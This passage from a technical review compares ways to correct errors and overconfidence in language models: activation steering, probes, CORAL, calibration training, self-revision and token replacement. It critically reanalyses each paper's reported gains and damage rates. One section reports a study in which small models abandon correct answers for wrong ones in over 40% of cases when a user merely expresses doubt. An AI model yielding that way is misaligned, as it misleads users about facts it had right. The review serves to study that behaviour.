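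Hedström and colleagues also warn that steering for one task could impair a model's other abilities, which they did not test. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) offers some evidence by applying MERA to a different task, reducing toxic language while keeping accuracy on MMLU. Adding MERA to the fixed edit from *Inference-Time Intervention* improved the balance between these two aims in every model tested. The paper's own method balanced them better than MERA in most settings, and the gap was particularly large for two Qwen models.

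### Steering only on questions the model is likely to fail

*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (Dong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaRAS, a method for mathematics and programming problems that makes a single decision for each question, before the model starts to reason. It edits individual neurons, which are single numbers inside a layer's feed-forward network.

AdaRAS chooses which neurons to edit by comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same problems. It averages each neuron's activity over every token of an attempt, then scores the neuron by subtracting its average on incorrect attempts from its average on correct ones. Only neurons whose two averages have opposite signs are kept. A neuron that averages 0.2 on correct attempts and −0.1 on incorrect ones is kept, while one that averages 0.9 and 0.4 is dropped despite its larger difference. AdaRAS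 edits the 50 remaining neurons with the largest scores, about 0.03% of all neurons. At every token the model generates, AdaRAS adds each selected neuron's score, multiplied by a common strength, to that neuron's activity.

Dong and colleagues found in early experiments that this edit fixed some wrong answers but made some correct ones wrong. They added a gate, a small classifier that uses the model's activations on the question to predict whether the unedited model will fail. The gate's AUROC was 83.47% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Because the gate acts before the model starts reasoning, it cannot detect whether a particular attempt has gone wrong.

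The experiments that isolate the gate's effect used Qwen3-1.7B on two very small tests:

| Correct answers | AIME 2024 (23 questions) | AIME 2025 (22 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11 (47.8%) | 9 (40.9%) |
| Random neurons | 8 (34.8%) | 6 (27.3%) |
| AdaRAS without the gate | 13 (56.5%) | 10 (45.5%) |
| AdaRAS with the gate | 14 (60.9%) | 12 (54.5%) |

The gate accounts for one extra correct answer on the first test and two on the second. The paper's headline gains of over 13 points amount to three questions per test. Even if the gated edit broke no correct answers, three fixes on one test would be weak evidence ($p = 0.25$). Combining the tests gives at best six fixes and no breakages ($p = 0.03$).

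Dong and colleagues do not count the correct answers that AdaRAS broke, but the table implies a minimum for the version without the gate. The gate can only turn the edit off for some questions, which restores their original answers. If this added two correct answers on AIME 2025, the ungated edit must have broken at least two of the nine originally correct answers, assuming the settings were otherwise the same. By the same reasoning, it broke at least one of 11 on AIME 2024. The table gives no such minimum for the gated version, which could have broken none.

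Gains were smaller on larger tests. Accuracy rose from 88.3% to 89.1% on 1,319 school arithmetic problems and from 84.8% to 86.4% on 500 competition problems. Dong and colleagues do not report results for AdaRAS without its gate on these tests. They did try ordinary steering with a probe's weights, and adding the gate to it raised accuracy on six of ten test sets and lowered it on the other four. On AIME 2025, the number of correct answers fell from 11 to nine, so the gate must have blocked at least two useful corrections.

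The way tokens are chosen greatly affects the results. The main experiments always took the most probable token, but the developers of Qwen3 recommend sampling tokens at random with particular settings. Dong and colleagues tried both methods with a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and averaged the sampling results over four runs.

| | Most probable token | Recommended random choice |
|---|---|---|
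| AIME 2024 | 56.5% → 65.2% | 60.9% → 62.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 63.6% → 77.3% | 75.0% → 76.1% |

With the recommended settings, the gain is about one point on each test, which is within the variation between runs. Much of AdaRAS's apparent benefit on this model may therefore come from compensating for a method of choosing tokens that doesn't suit the model.

### Correcting an attention head when it drifts

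A solution can be right for many steps before one mistake makes it wrong. A gate that reads only the question will miss such a mistake on a problem the model usually solves. Manifold-guided attention steering (MAGS) instead monitors the model while it reasons. In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) look for a few directions in which an attention head's output differs between incorrect and correct solutions. They call the space these directions span the error subspace.

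For each attention head, the method averages the output over incorrect attempts at a problem and subtracts the average over correct attempts at the same problem. The subtraction removes whatever the problem's topic contributes to both averages. The method repeats this for many problems, then uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in the differences.

These directions form the rows of a matrix $B$. While the model is generating a solution, the method compares a head's output $a$ with $\mu$, its average over all correct solutions:

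$$\text{score} = \|B(a - \mu)\|^2$$

If the score exceeds the head's threshold, the method removes some or all of the deviation within the subspace:

$$a' = a - \alpha B^\top B(a - \mu)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength, between 0 and 1. Suppose a head outputs two numbers, the error subspace is the first number, and the average output for correct solutions is $(1, 2)$. An output of $(4, 3)$ deviates by 3 in the first number, so its score is 9. This exceeds a threshold of 4, so at full strength the output becomes $(1, 3)$. The second number doesn't change because only the first is associated with errors.

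The score measures only distance, so an output of $(-2, 3)$ would also score 9, even if errors always make the first number larger. The method would then change an output that had moved away from the errors. Using one average for all problems can also lead the method to change correct answers, because an unusual topic can produce a large deviation without any mistake.

The threshold used by Li, Guruprasad and colleagues inevitably disturbs some correct steps, although they say it leaves them alone. They set it at a chosen percentile of the token scores in correct solutions. At the 99th percentile, the edit would act on 1% of those tokens. If triggers were independent, a correct solution of 500 tokens would have a 0.7% chance of receiving no edits. Real triggers probably cluster, which would spare more solutions, but many correct ones would still receive at least one edit. The paper does not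 report which percentile it used or how often the edit acted.

The method edits at most three heads, chosen for how well their scores separated correct from incorrect solutions on new problems. Few heads did this even moderately well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers highlight heads with an AUROC above 65%.

| Accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, no edit | Llama, MAGS | Gemma-4-E4B, no edit | Gemma, MAGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
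| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 47.8% | 53.0% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.9% | 91.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 56.1% | 60.4% | 56.0% | 60.4% |
| MBPP (programming) | 56.2% | 57.4% | 58.7% | 60.4% |

Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, which is more consistent than most results in this field. The largest gain, for Llama on MATH-500, is probably somewhat inflated, because the 53.0% in the table is the best of six settings the researchers tried. Four of the others, counting duplicates, fell between 49.2% and 50.2%, only 1.4 to 2.4 points above the unedited model.

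Li, Guruprasad and colleagues do not count the correct answers that MAGS broke. Their 95% confidence intervals for accuracy overlap even for the largest gain, where the interval is 42.8–51.6% without the edit and 48.6–57.4% with it. A paired test could be more conclusive, but it would require the numbers of fixed and broken answers.

The paper reports perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, as indirect evidence that the edit is safe. On MATH-500, Llama's perplexity was 1.229 without the edit and 1.227 with it. This suggests the text stayed fluent, but a solution with a wrong digit can be just as fluent as a correct one.

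On HumanEval, a fixed edit based on *Inference-Time Intervention* and trained on correct and incorrect solutions lowered Gemma's accuracy from 56.0% to 46.3%. It therefore broke at least 16 of the 92 programs that had been correct, a damage rate of at least 17%. MAGS raised accuracy on the same test, so intervening less often, or on fewer heads, seems to have avoided much of that harm.

### Strengthening features of correct answers

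All three methods above act only when a signal indicates likely failure. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025; ICML 2026) instead finds features associated with correct answers and strengthens them on every input.

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express each activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Some features correspond to recognizable topics or kinds of text. CorrSteer calculates the correlation between each feature's activity during an answer and the answer's correctness. Its main version selects the feature with the highest correlation in each layer. At every generated token, it adds that feature's direction to the layer's activation, multiplied by the feature's average activity on correct answers. A more cautious version keeps only the features that improve accuracy on a separate set of questions.

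Suppressing features associated with wrong answers worked badly. When Cho and colleagues subtracted one such feature in each layer, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on one set of questions about social bias fell from 75.4% to 12.2%. They suggest that many of these features merely happen to be active during errors, so subtracting them adds noise.

CorrSteer has no gate, but it measures the harm more openly than the other methods do. Its Side Effect Ratio is the number of broken answers divided by the total number fixed or broken. The figures are averages over several runs with Gemma-2-2B. Fine-tuning is ordinary further training of the model's parameters.

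| | Fixed | Broken | Side Effect Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, main version | 697 | 182 | 0.21 |
| MMLU, cautious version | 570 | 131 | 0.19 |
| MMLU, fine-tuning | 1,616 | 1,108 | 0.41 |
| GSM8K, main version | 42 | 326 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K, cautious version | 46 | 61 | 0.59 |
| GSM8K, fine-tuning | 116 | 213 | 0.65 |

On MMLU, the main version of CorrSteer and fine-tuning reached almost the same accuracy, 55.5% and 55.8%, compared with 52.2% for the unedited model. But fine-tuning corrected more wrong answers and damaged more correct ones. The results seem to cover MMLU's full test set of about 14,000 questions. If so, CorrSteer corrected about 10% of the unedited model's wrong answers and damaged 2.5% of its correct ones, while fine-tuning corrected about 24% and damaged about 15%.

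The ratio doesn't account for how many answers were correct before the edit, so it varies with the model's starting accuracy. An edit that fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of correct ones has a ratio of 0.14 if the model starts at 50% accuracy, and 0.60 if it starts at 90%. A value below 0.5 means only that the edit fixed more answers than it broke. The lay summary of *CorrSteer* on the conference's website describes a slightly different measure, the number of unrelated answers that change for each improvement. Dividing the number of broken answers by the number of fixed ones would give 0.26 for the main version on MMLU instead of 0.21.

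Much of CorrSteer's gain on MMLU may come from putting answers in a more readable format. In one run, CorrSteer raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.3%, but forcing the unedited model to choose A, B, C or D raised it to 55.4%. On MMLU-Pro, where the main comparison already restricted the model to valid options, CorrSteer gained only half a point. Cho and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation: when they removed the features related to punctuation and formatting and kept those related to subjects such as medicine and mathematics, 89% of the MMLU gain remained. But a feature with a medical label could also make the model more likely to answer with a single letter.

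The control with random features is inconclusive. It reduced MMLU accuracy to 6.3%, which the paper describes as comparable to chance, but guessing among four options would give 25%. The random edit must therefore have stopped the model from giving a valid answer to most questions.

On GSM8K, which tests multi-step reasoning, the main version of the fixed edit lowered average accuracy from 54.4% to 40.3%. It broke an average of 326 correct answers per run, with a standard deviation of 371. A fixed vector built from average differences in activations broke 722 and fixed none. Cho and colleagues think that different steps of a solution need different edits, and they suggest varying the edit's strength from token to token.

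## Is an internal edit better than a correction made outside the model?

PCHI rescales attention heads when a probe flags a confident answer as probably wrong. Software could instead respond to the flag by changing "yes" to "no" or printing the probe's estimate next to the answer. An internal edit is harder to build and needs full access to the model, so it should have some advantage over these options.

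### Would the probe alone do as well?

The design of PCHI limits that advantage. When the method edits only the last token before "yes" or "no", without an attention mask, it can change a "yes" only if the probe flags that answer. At the same threshold, a rule that changed every flagged "yes" to "no" would therefore correct at least as many wrong answers as the edit, and damage at least as many correct ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues did not test such a rule, so this conclusion rests on how the method works.

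Suppose that Qwen's probe flags 90% of the confident wrong answers and 20% of the confident correct ones. For 1,000 confident answers, of which 780 are correct, the results would be:

| | Wrong answers changed to "no" | Correct answers changed to "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Change every flagged answer | 198 of 220 | 156 of 780 |
| PCHI, at its published rates | 181 of 220 | 84 of 780 |

PCHI looks more selective here, but the simple rule would also spare more correct answers with a stricter threshold. A fair test would adjust the threshold until both methods damaged the same number of correct answers. If the probe's scores for correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a probe alone would match PCHI's rates on Qwen with an AUROC of about 94%, and 81% would be enough on Gemma. The paper shows the probes' AUROC only as heat maps for the training problems.

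The edit could still beat the probe, because the edit's result depends on more than the probe's estimate. If two "yes" answers get the same estimate, the one with the larger gap between the "yes" and "no" logits is more likely to stay "yes". The edit thus combines the probe's estimate with the model's confidence, and the later layers may add evidence. However, a small regression on the estimate and the logit gap could also combine them without an internal edit.

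The same question arises for graded confidence. A reader learns more from "estimated chance of error: 85%" than from "no". The probe's estimate is already calibrated, so its ECE might be lower than the 11.7 points of PCHI's last-token edit on Qwen, or even the 9.2 points of the joint edit. A fair comparison for the joint edit would be a rule that pools all five probes' estimates.

### CORAL reads activations but corrects probabilities

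*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) combines an internal detector with an external correction for multiple-choice questions. The model processes the question once with each option and gives option $j$ a probability $p_j$. A small neural network reads the activations for that option's tokens in one layer and predicts the residual $r_j = y_j - p_j$, where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for every other. Adding this residual to $p_j$ would make the probability perfect. The squared residuals sum to the question's Brier score, so accurate predictions improve that score. Training also penalizes large predictions, which keeps the correction small when the evidence is weak.

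CORAL subtracts the average prediction from each option's prediction, so that the corrections $\tilde{r}_j$ sum to zero. It then adds them to the probabilities, sets any negative result to zero and rescales:

$$p'_j = \frac{\max(p_j + \gamma \tilde{r}_j,\ 0)}{\sum_k \max(p_k + \gamma \tilde{r}_k,\ 0)}$$

A correction strength of $\gamma = 1$ worked best. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" 0.60, "Canberra" 0.30 and "Melbourne" 0.10, and the corrections are −0.35, +0.35 and 0. The new probabilities are 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10, so the answer changes from "Sydney" to "Canberra". Temperature scaling cannot change which answer is most probable.

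The paper calls the method steering and once describes $\gamma$ as controlling the size of activation shifts, but the formula changes only the probabilities. Miao and colleagues also describe an additive correction to the base probabilities in their slides for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

They tested CORAL on three models with 7 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They also applied the fixed edit from *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI), which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads. These are accuracies averaged over the three models:

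| | No correction | CORAL | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.8% | 64.1% | 59.5% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 58.5% | 73.0% | 58.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.3% | 77.2% | 69.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 60.1% | 70.6% | 59.5% |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 78.4% | 81.9% | 71.8% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 49.4% | 63.8% | 48.8% |
| Math-MC (mathematics) | 47.2% | 49.1% | 29.0% |

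For the first three tests, the network trained on other questions from the same source. The last four tests measure transfer, using a network trained only on RACE and CommonsenseQA. Average ECE on those four fell from 16.3 to 6.7 points, and ECE fell for every combination of model and test.

The paper reports gains of 10% on the first group and 14% on the second relative to the starting accuracy, or 5.9 and 7.6 percentage points. RACE accounts for over 80% of the total gain in the first group, and the average gain on MMLU and CommonsenseQA is only 1.6 points. Transfer to Math-MC was also modest. Mistral's accuracy rises from 44.9% to 45.7% in the paper, but the slides by Miao and colleagues start from 27.4%, which makes a gain of 0.8 points look like 18. The starting figure in the slides is close to ITI's score of 27.6%.

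ITI's figures need checking too. For all three models, its accuracy is 61.4% of the uncorrected accuracy on Math-MC, 91.6% on HellaSwag and 96.2% on MMLU. Separate experiments on different models would be very unlikely to produce such similar ratios, so another group should repeat this comparison before anyone relies on it.

Miao and colleagues also applied CorrSteer to DeepSeek. This fixed edit, which strengthens features associated with correct answers, left MMLU accuracy at about 51% and ECE at 22 points, while CORAL reached 54.0% accuracy and an ECE of 6.2 points. Neither comparison includes a gated edit, so neither tests whether editing activations would add anything to the same detector.

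Their analysis of attention heads suggests why editing a few heads might do little. They trained a separate probe on each of DeepSeek's 960 heads to predict the residual. The best probe explained only 8.5% of the residual's variation, and the top 48 heads together held 15.8% of the total signal. A network that takes a whole layer as input can combine many weak signals. However, a head that predicts errors poorly might still have a strong influence on them.

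CORAL's main results combine questions the model originally answered correctly with those it got wrong, so they do not show how many correct answers CORAL broke. Part of the gain may also come from correcting a bias in how answers are scored. The model rates each option's text separately, which can favour common phrases or options of a certain length. A trained network could learn to undo that bias without detecting any mistake in the model's reasoning.

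### A temperature for each answer, or training for honest confidence

Adaptive temperature methods also correct the output, but they set the temperature separately for each input. Li, Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Xie and colleagues that predicts the temperature for language models. Suppose "Ottawa" and "Sydney" each have a probability of 0.90 and a single alternative. If the method used $T = 1$ for "Ottawa" and $T = 4$ for "Sydney", "Ottawa" would stay at 0.90 and "Sydney" would fall to 0.63.

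Like ordinary temperature scaling, such a method cannot change the answer or turn a "yes" into a "no". Its correction and damage rates by PCHI's definitions would both be zero, even if it lowered the probability of "yes" from 98% to 60% on every wrong answer. A comparison with PCHI would therefore have to use AUROC or a cutoff above 50%. The method's selectivity depends on the predictor's input. If the input is only the question, the predictor must assign the same temperature to right and wrong attempts at it.

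Training can reduce overconfidence before the model is used, but current training is partly responsible for the problem. Miao and colleagues note that common methods of training on human preferences worsen calibration, and Li, Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the reward signals favour high confidence whether or not the answer is correct.

One remedy is to penalize inaccurate confidence during training. Let $q$ be the model's stated confidence and $y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a penalty of $(q-y)^2$. If answers of a certain kind are right 30% of the time, the expected penalty is

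$$0.3(1-q)^2 + 0.7q^2$$

The penalty is 0.57 at a confidence of 90% and reaches its minimum of 0.21 at 30%. A model that cannot tell its correct answers from its wrong ones minimizes the penalty by giving all of them 30%. The penalty encourages the model to use any evidence it has about individual answers, but does not supply that evidence. Training also changes parameters that the model uses for every question, so it can alter the answers as well as the confidence. An evaluation should count changes in answers and changes in confidence, each separately for correct and wrong answers.

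### Asking the model to reconsider

Correction through text, such as the repeated rewriting that Bilal and colleagues tested, does not require access to the model's activations. When Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 500 competition mathematics problems by a vote over eight attempts, its accuracy was 29.4%. Accuracy was 58.0% when each attempt went through four rounds of criticism and rewriting before the vote.

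The score was still 55.6% without the written criticism, so most of the gain came from continuing and rewriting the solution. Some of the gain may come only from more readable formatting, as in other tests of self-revision. The gains on other models were smaller. Llama-3.1-8B's average over five tests rose from 20.5% to 24.9%, but its score on one of them, AIME 2025, fell from 10.0% to 6.7%. The paper plots how often answers changed from wrong to correct and from correct to wrong, but does not give the numbers.

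The method also requires much more computation. Each attempt takes an initial response and three more in each round, 13 in total, so eight attempts take 104 responses instead of eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare it with a vote using the same amount of computation. A much larger ordinary vote might achieve part of the same gain, although they found that extra attempts tend to repeat the same lines of reasoning.

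Challenging a model's answer without giving evidence of an error can do much more harm than good. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked two small models trivia questions and challenged their answers with one of four fixed messages, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer replaced with a wrong one | 41.8% | 43.1% |
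| Correct answer withdrawn without a replacement | 1.4% | 8.2% |
| Wrong answer replaced with the correct one | 12.5% | 14.0% |

The challenge is the textual counterpart of a fixed edit, because it puts the same pressure on right and wrong answers. If withdrawn answers count as damage, the challenge would raise accuracy only for a Qwen that had been right on fewer than 22% of questions, or a Llama that had been right on fewer than 21%. In the initial screening, Qwen answered 46.6% correctly and Llama 56.0%.

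The prompt's effect also depended on its wording, and the two models responded in opposite ways. Qwen replaced 49.7% of its correct answers after a message expressing simple doubt and 37.7% after one saying that the answer had upset the user. For Llama, the figures were 37.8% and 52.4%. A wording that does less harm to one model may therefore do more harm to another.

Aamir and Bin Adil also looked for a direction in the activations that would predict when a model was about to give up a correct answer. On questions outside the training set, the best AUROC was 58.2% for Qwen and 54.8% for Llama. Both were below the 70% minimum they had set in advance, so they did not test an internal edit.

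### Letting a stronger model write a few tokens

A correction can also change the text while the model is still writing. In Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, a stronger model occasionally writes one token of a weaker model's solution, and the weaker model then continues. The gate compares the two models' probabilities for the next token:

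$$s_t = -\sum_y p_{\text{weak}}(y)\,\log p_{\text{strong}}(y)$$

The score $s_t$ is high when the weaker model assigns high probability to tokens that the stronger model finds improbable. The stronger model takes over if $s_t$ is above a fixed threshold and well above its average over the previous 64 tokens. Many of the tokens that trigger a takeover begin or redirect a line of reasoning, such as "but" or "wait".

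The weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B, averaged 13.0% accuracy on six mathematics tests. Accuracy rose to 29.1% when the stronger model, Qwen3-8B, wrote about 4% of the tokens, and to 52.4% when it wrote about 13%. Replacing a random 25% of tokens raised accuracy only to 26.4%, so the choice of tokens mattered.

Of 400 problems, 152 went from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. A problem seems to count as correct here if the model solved it at least once in eight attempts. In the published tables, the weaker model solved 188 problems this way on its own and 337 with about 13% of the tokens replaced. The difference is 149, which equals 152 minus three. On that reading, the correction rate is 152 of the 212 problems the model failed on its own (72%), and the damage rate is three of the 188 it solved (1.6%).

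This measure of damage is lenient because it counts a problem as broken only if all eight new attempts fail. The damage to single-attempt accuracy can be greater. When Qwen3-8B wrote about 6% of the tokens for Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 75.4% to 72.0%, even though the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 93% to 97%.

The method relies on knowledge that the weaker model may lack, and Qwen3-8B alone reached 78.1% on the same tests. The gate must also run both models at every token, so Shen and colleagues present it mainly as a diagnostic tool. A version that uses less compute calls the stronger model only when the weaker one is uncertain about the next token. It reached 65.8% while replacing about 8% of the tokens.

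### What each approach requires

These methods pursue different aims, so no single score can rank them. Their practical requirements are easier to compare.

| | Access to activations | Labelled answers | Extra work per question | Known harm to correct answers | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | Read | Needed for training | Very little | Not tested against PCHI | A warning or a chance of error |
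| PCHI | Read and edit | 5,000 training problems | Little | 5.1% or 10.8% lose their "yes" on Qwen | "Yes" or "no" |
| CORAL | Read | 8,400–10,000 questions | About 20 milliseconds | Only net accuracy reported | An option and its new probability |
| Adaptive temperature | Depends on the predictor | Needed for training | Little | Cannot change answers, but can lower deserved confidence | The same answer with a new probability |
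| Training for calibration | None after training | Needed for the penalty above | None | Can affect any response | An ordinary response |
| Repeated rewriting | None | None | 13 responses per attempt | Plotted without values | The answer that wins the vote |
| Token replacement | None, but needs both models' token probabilities | None | A second, larger model | About 1.6%, by a lenient count | A solution written by two models |

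Rewriting may be the only option in the table for a company that uses a model only through a provider's interface. A company that runs an open model can read its activations, and a probe or CORAL would be simpler to add than PCHI.

### What an internal edit can do that a later correction cannot

A correction applied to the finished output comes too late to help with a long solution. If a model makes a mistake in the second step, lowering its confidence at the end will not repair the steps that followed. An edit during the reasoning can change everything the model writes afterwards, and manifold-guided attention steering (MAGS) tries to prevent errors this way. Token replacement also affects later steps, because the model reads each new token before it continues, so an internal edit is only one way to get the advantage of acting early.

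An internal edit can also change how the model processes a piece of text without changing the text. In the clearest example, PCHI's joint edit to the activations of the five template tokens changed 63.3% of Qwen's confident wrong answers from "yes" to "no". Replacing those tokens with other text would only spoil the format. The edit must have worked through later computation, since it did not touch the token where the model chooses between the two words.

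The choice matters most in free text, where there is no confidence field to overwrite. Ji, Yu and colleagues made the wording of whole replies more doubtful, mainly when the answers were wrong. Software could instead attach a warning to a reply, but the reply would still sound certain. However, the internal edit lost some correct answers, which attaching a warning would not do.

The case is weaker when a system continues working after stating its confidence. An agent might search the web if it writes "no" but act immediately if it writes "yes". An internal edit could make the search more likely, but so could software that replaced "yes" with "no" before the agent continued, because the agent would read the new word. Li, Zhang and colleagues end their experiment at the confidence field, so it cannot show whether the two interventions would lead to different actions.

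For a yes-or-no field or a fixed list of options, an external correction is also easier to revise. The software can store the original answer, the original confidence and the probe's estimate. If the threshold proves too strict, an engineer can change it and recalculate every decision without running the model again.
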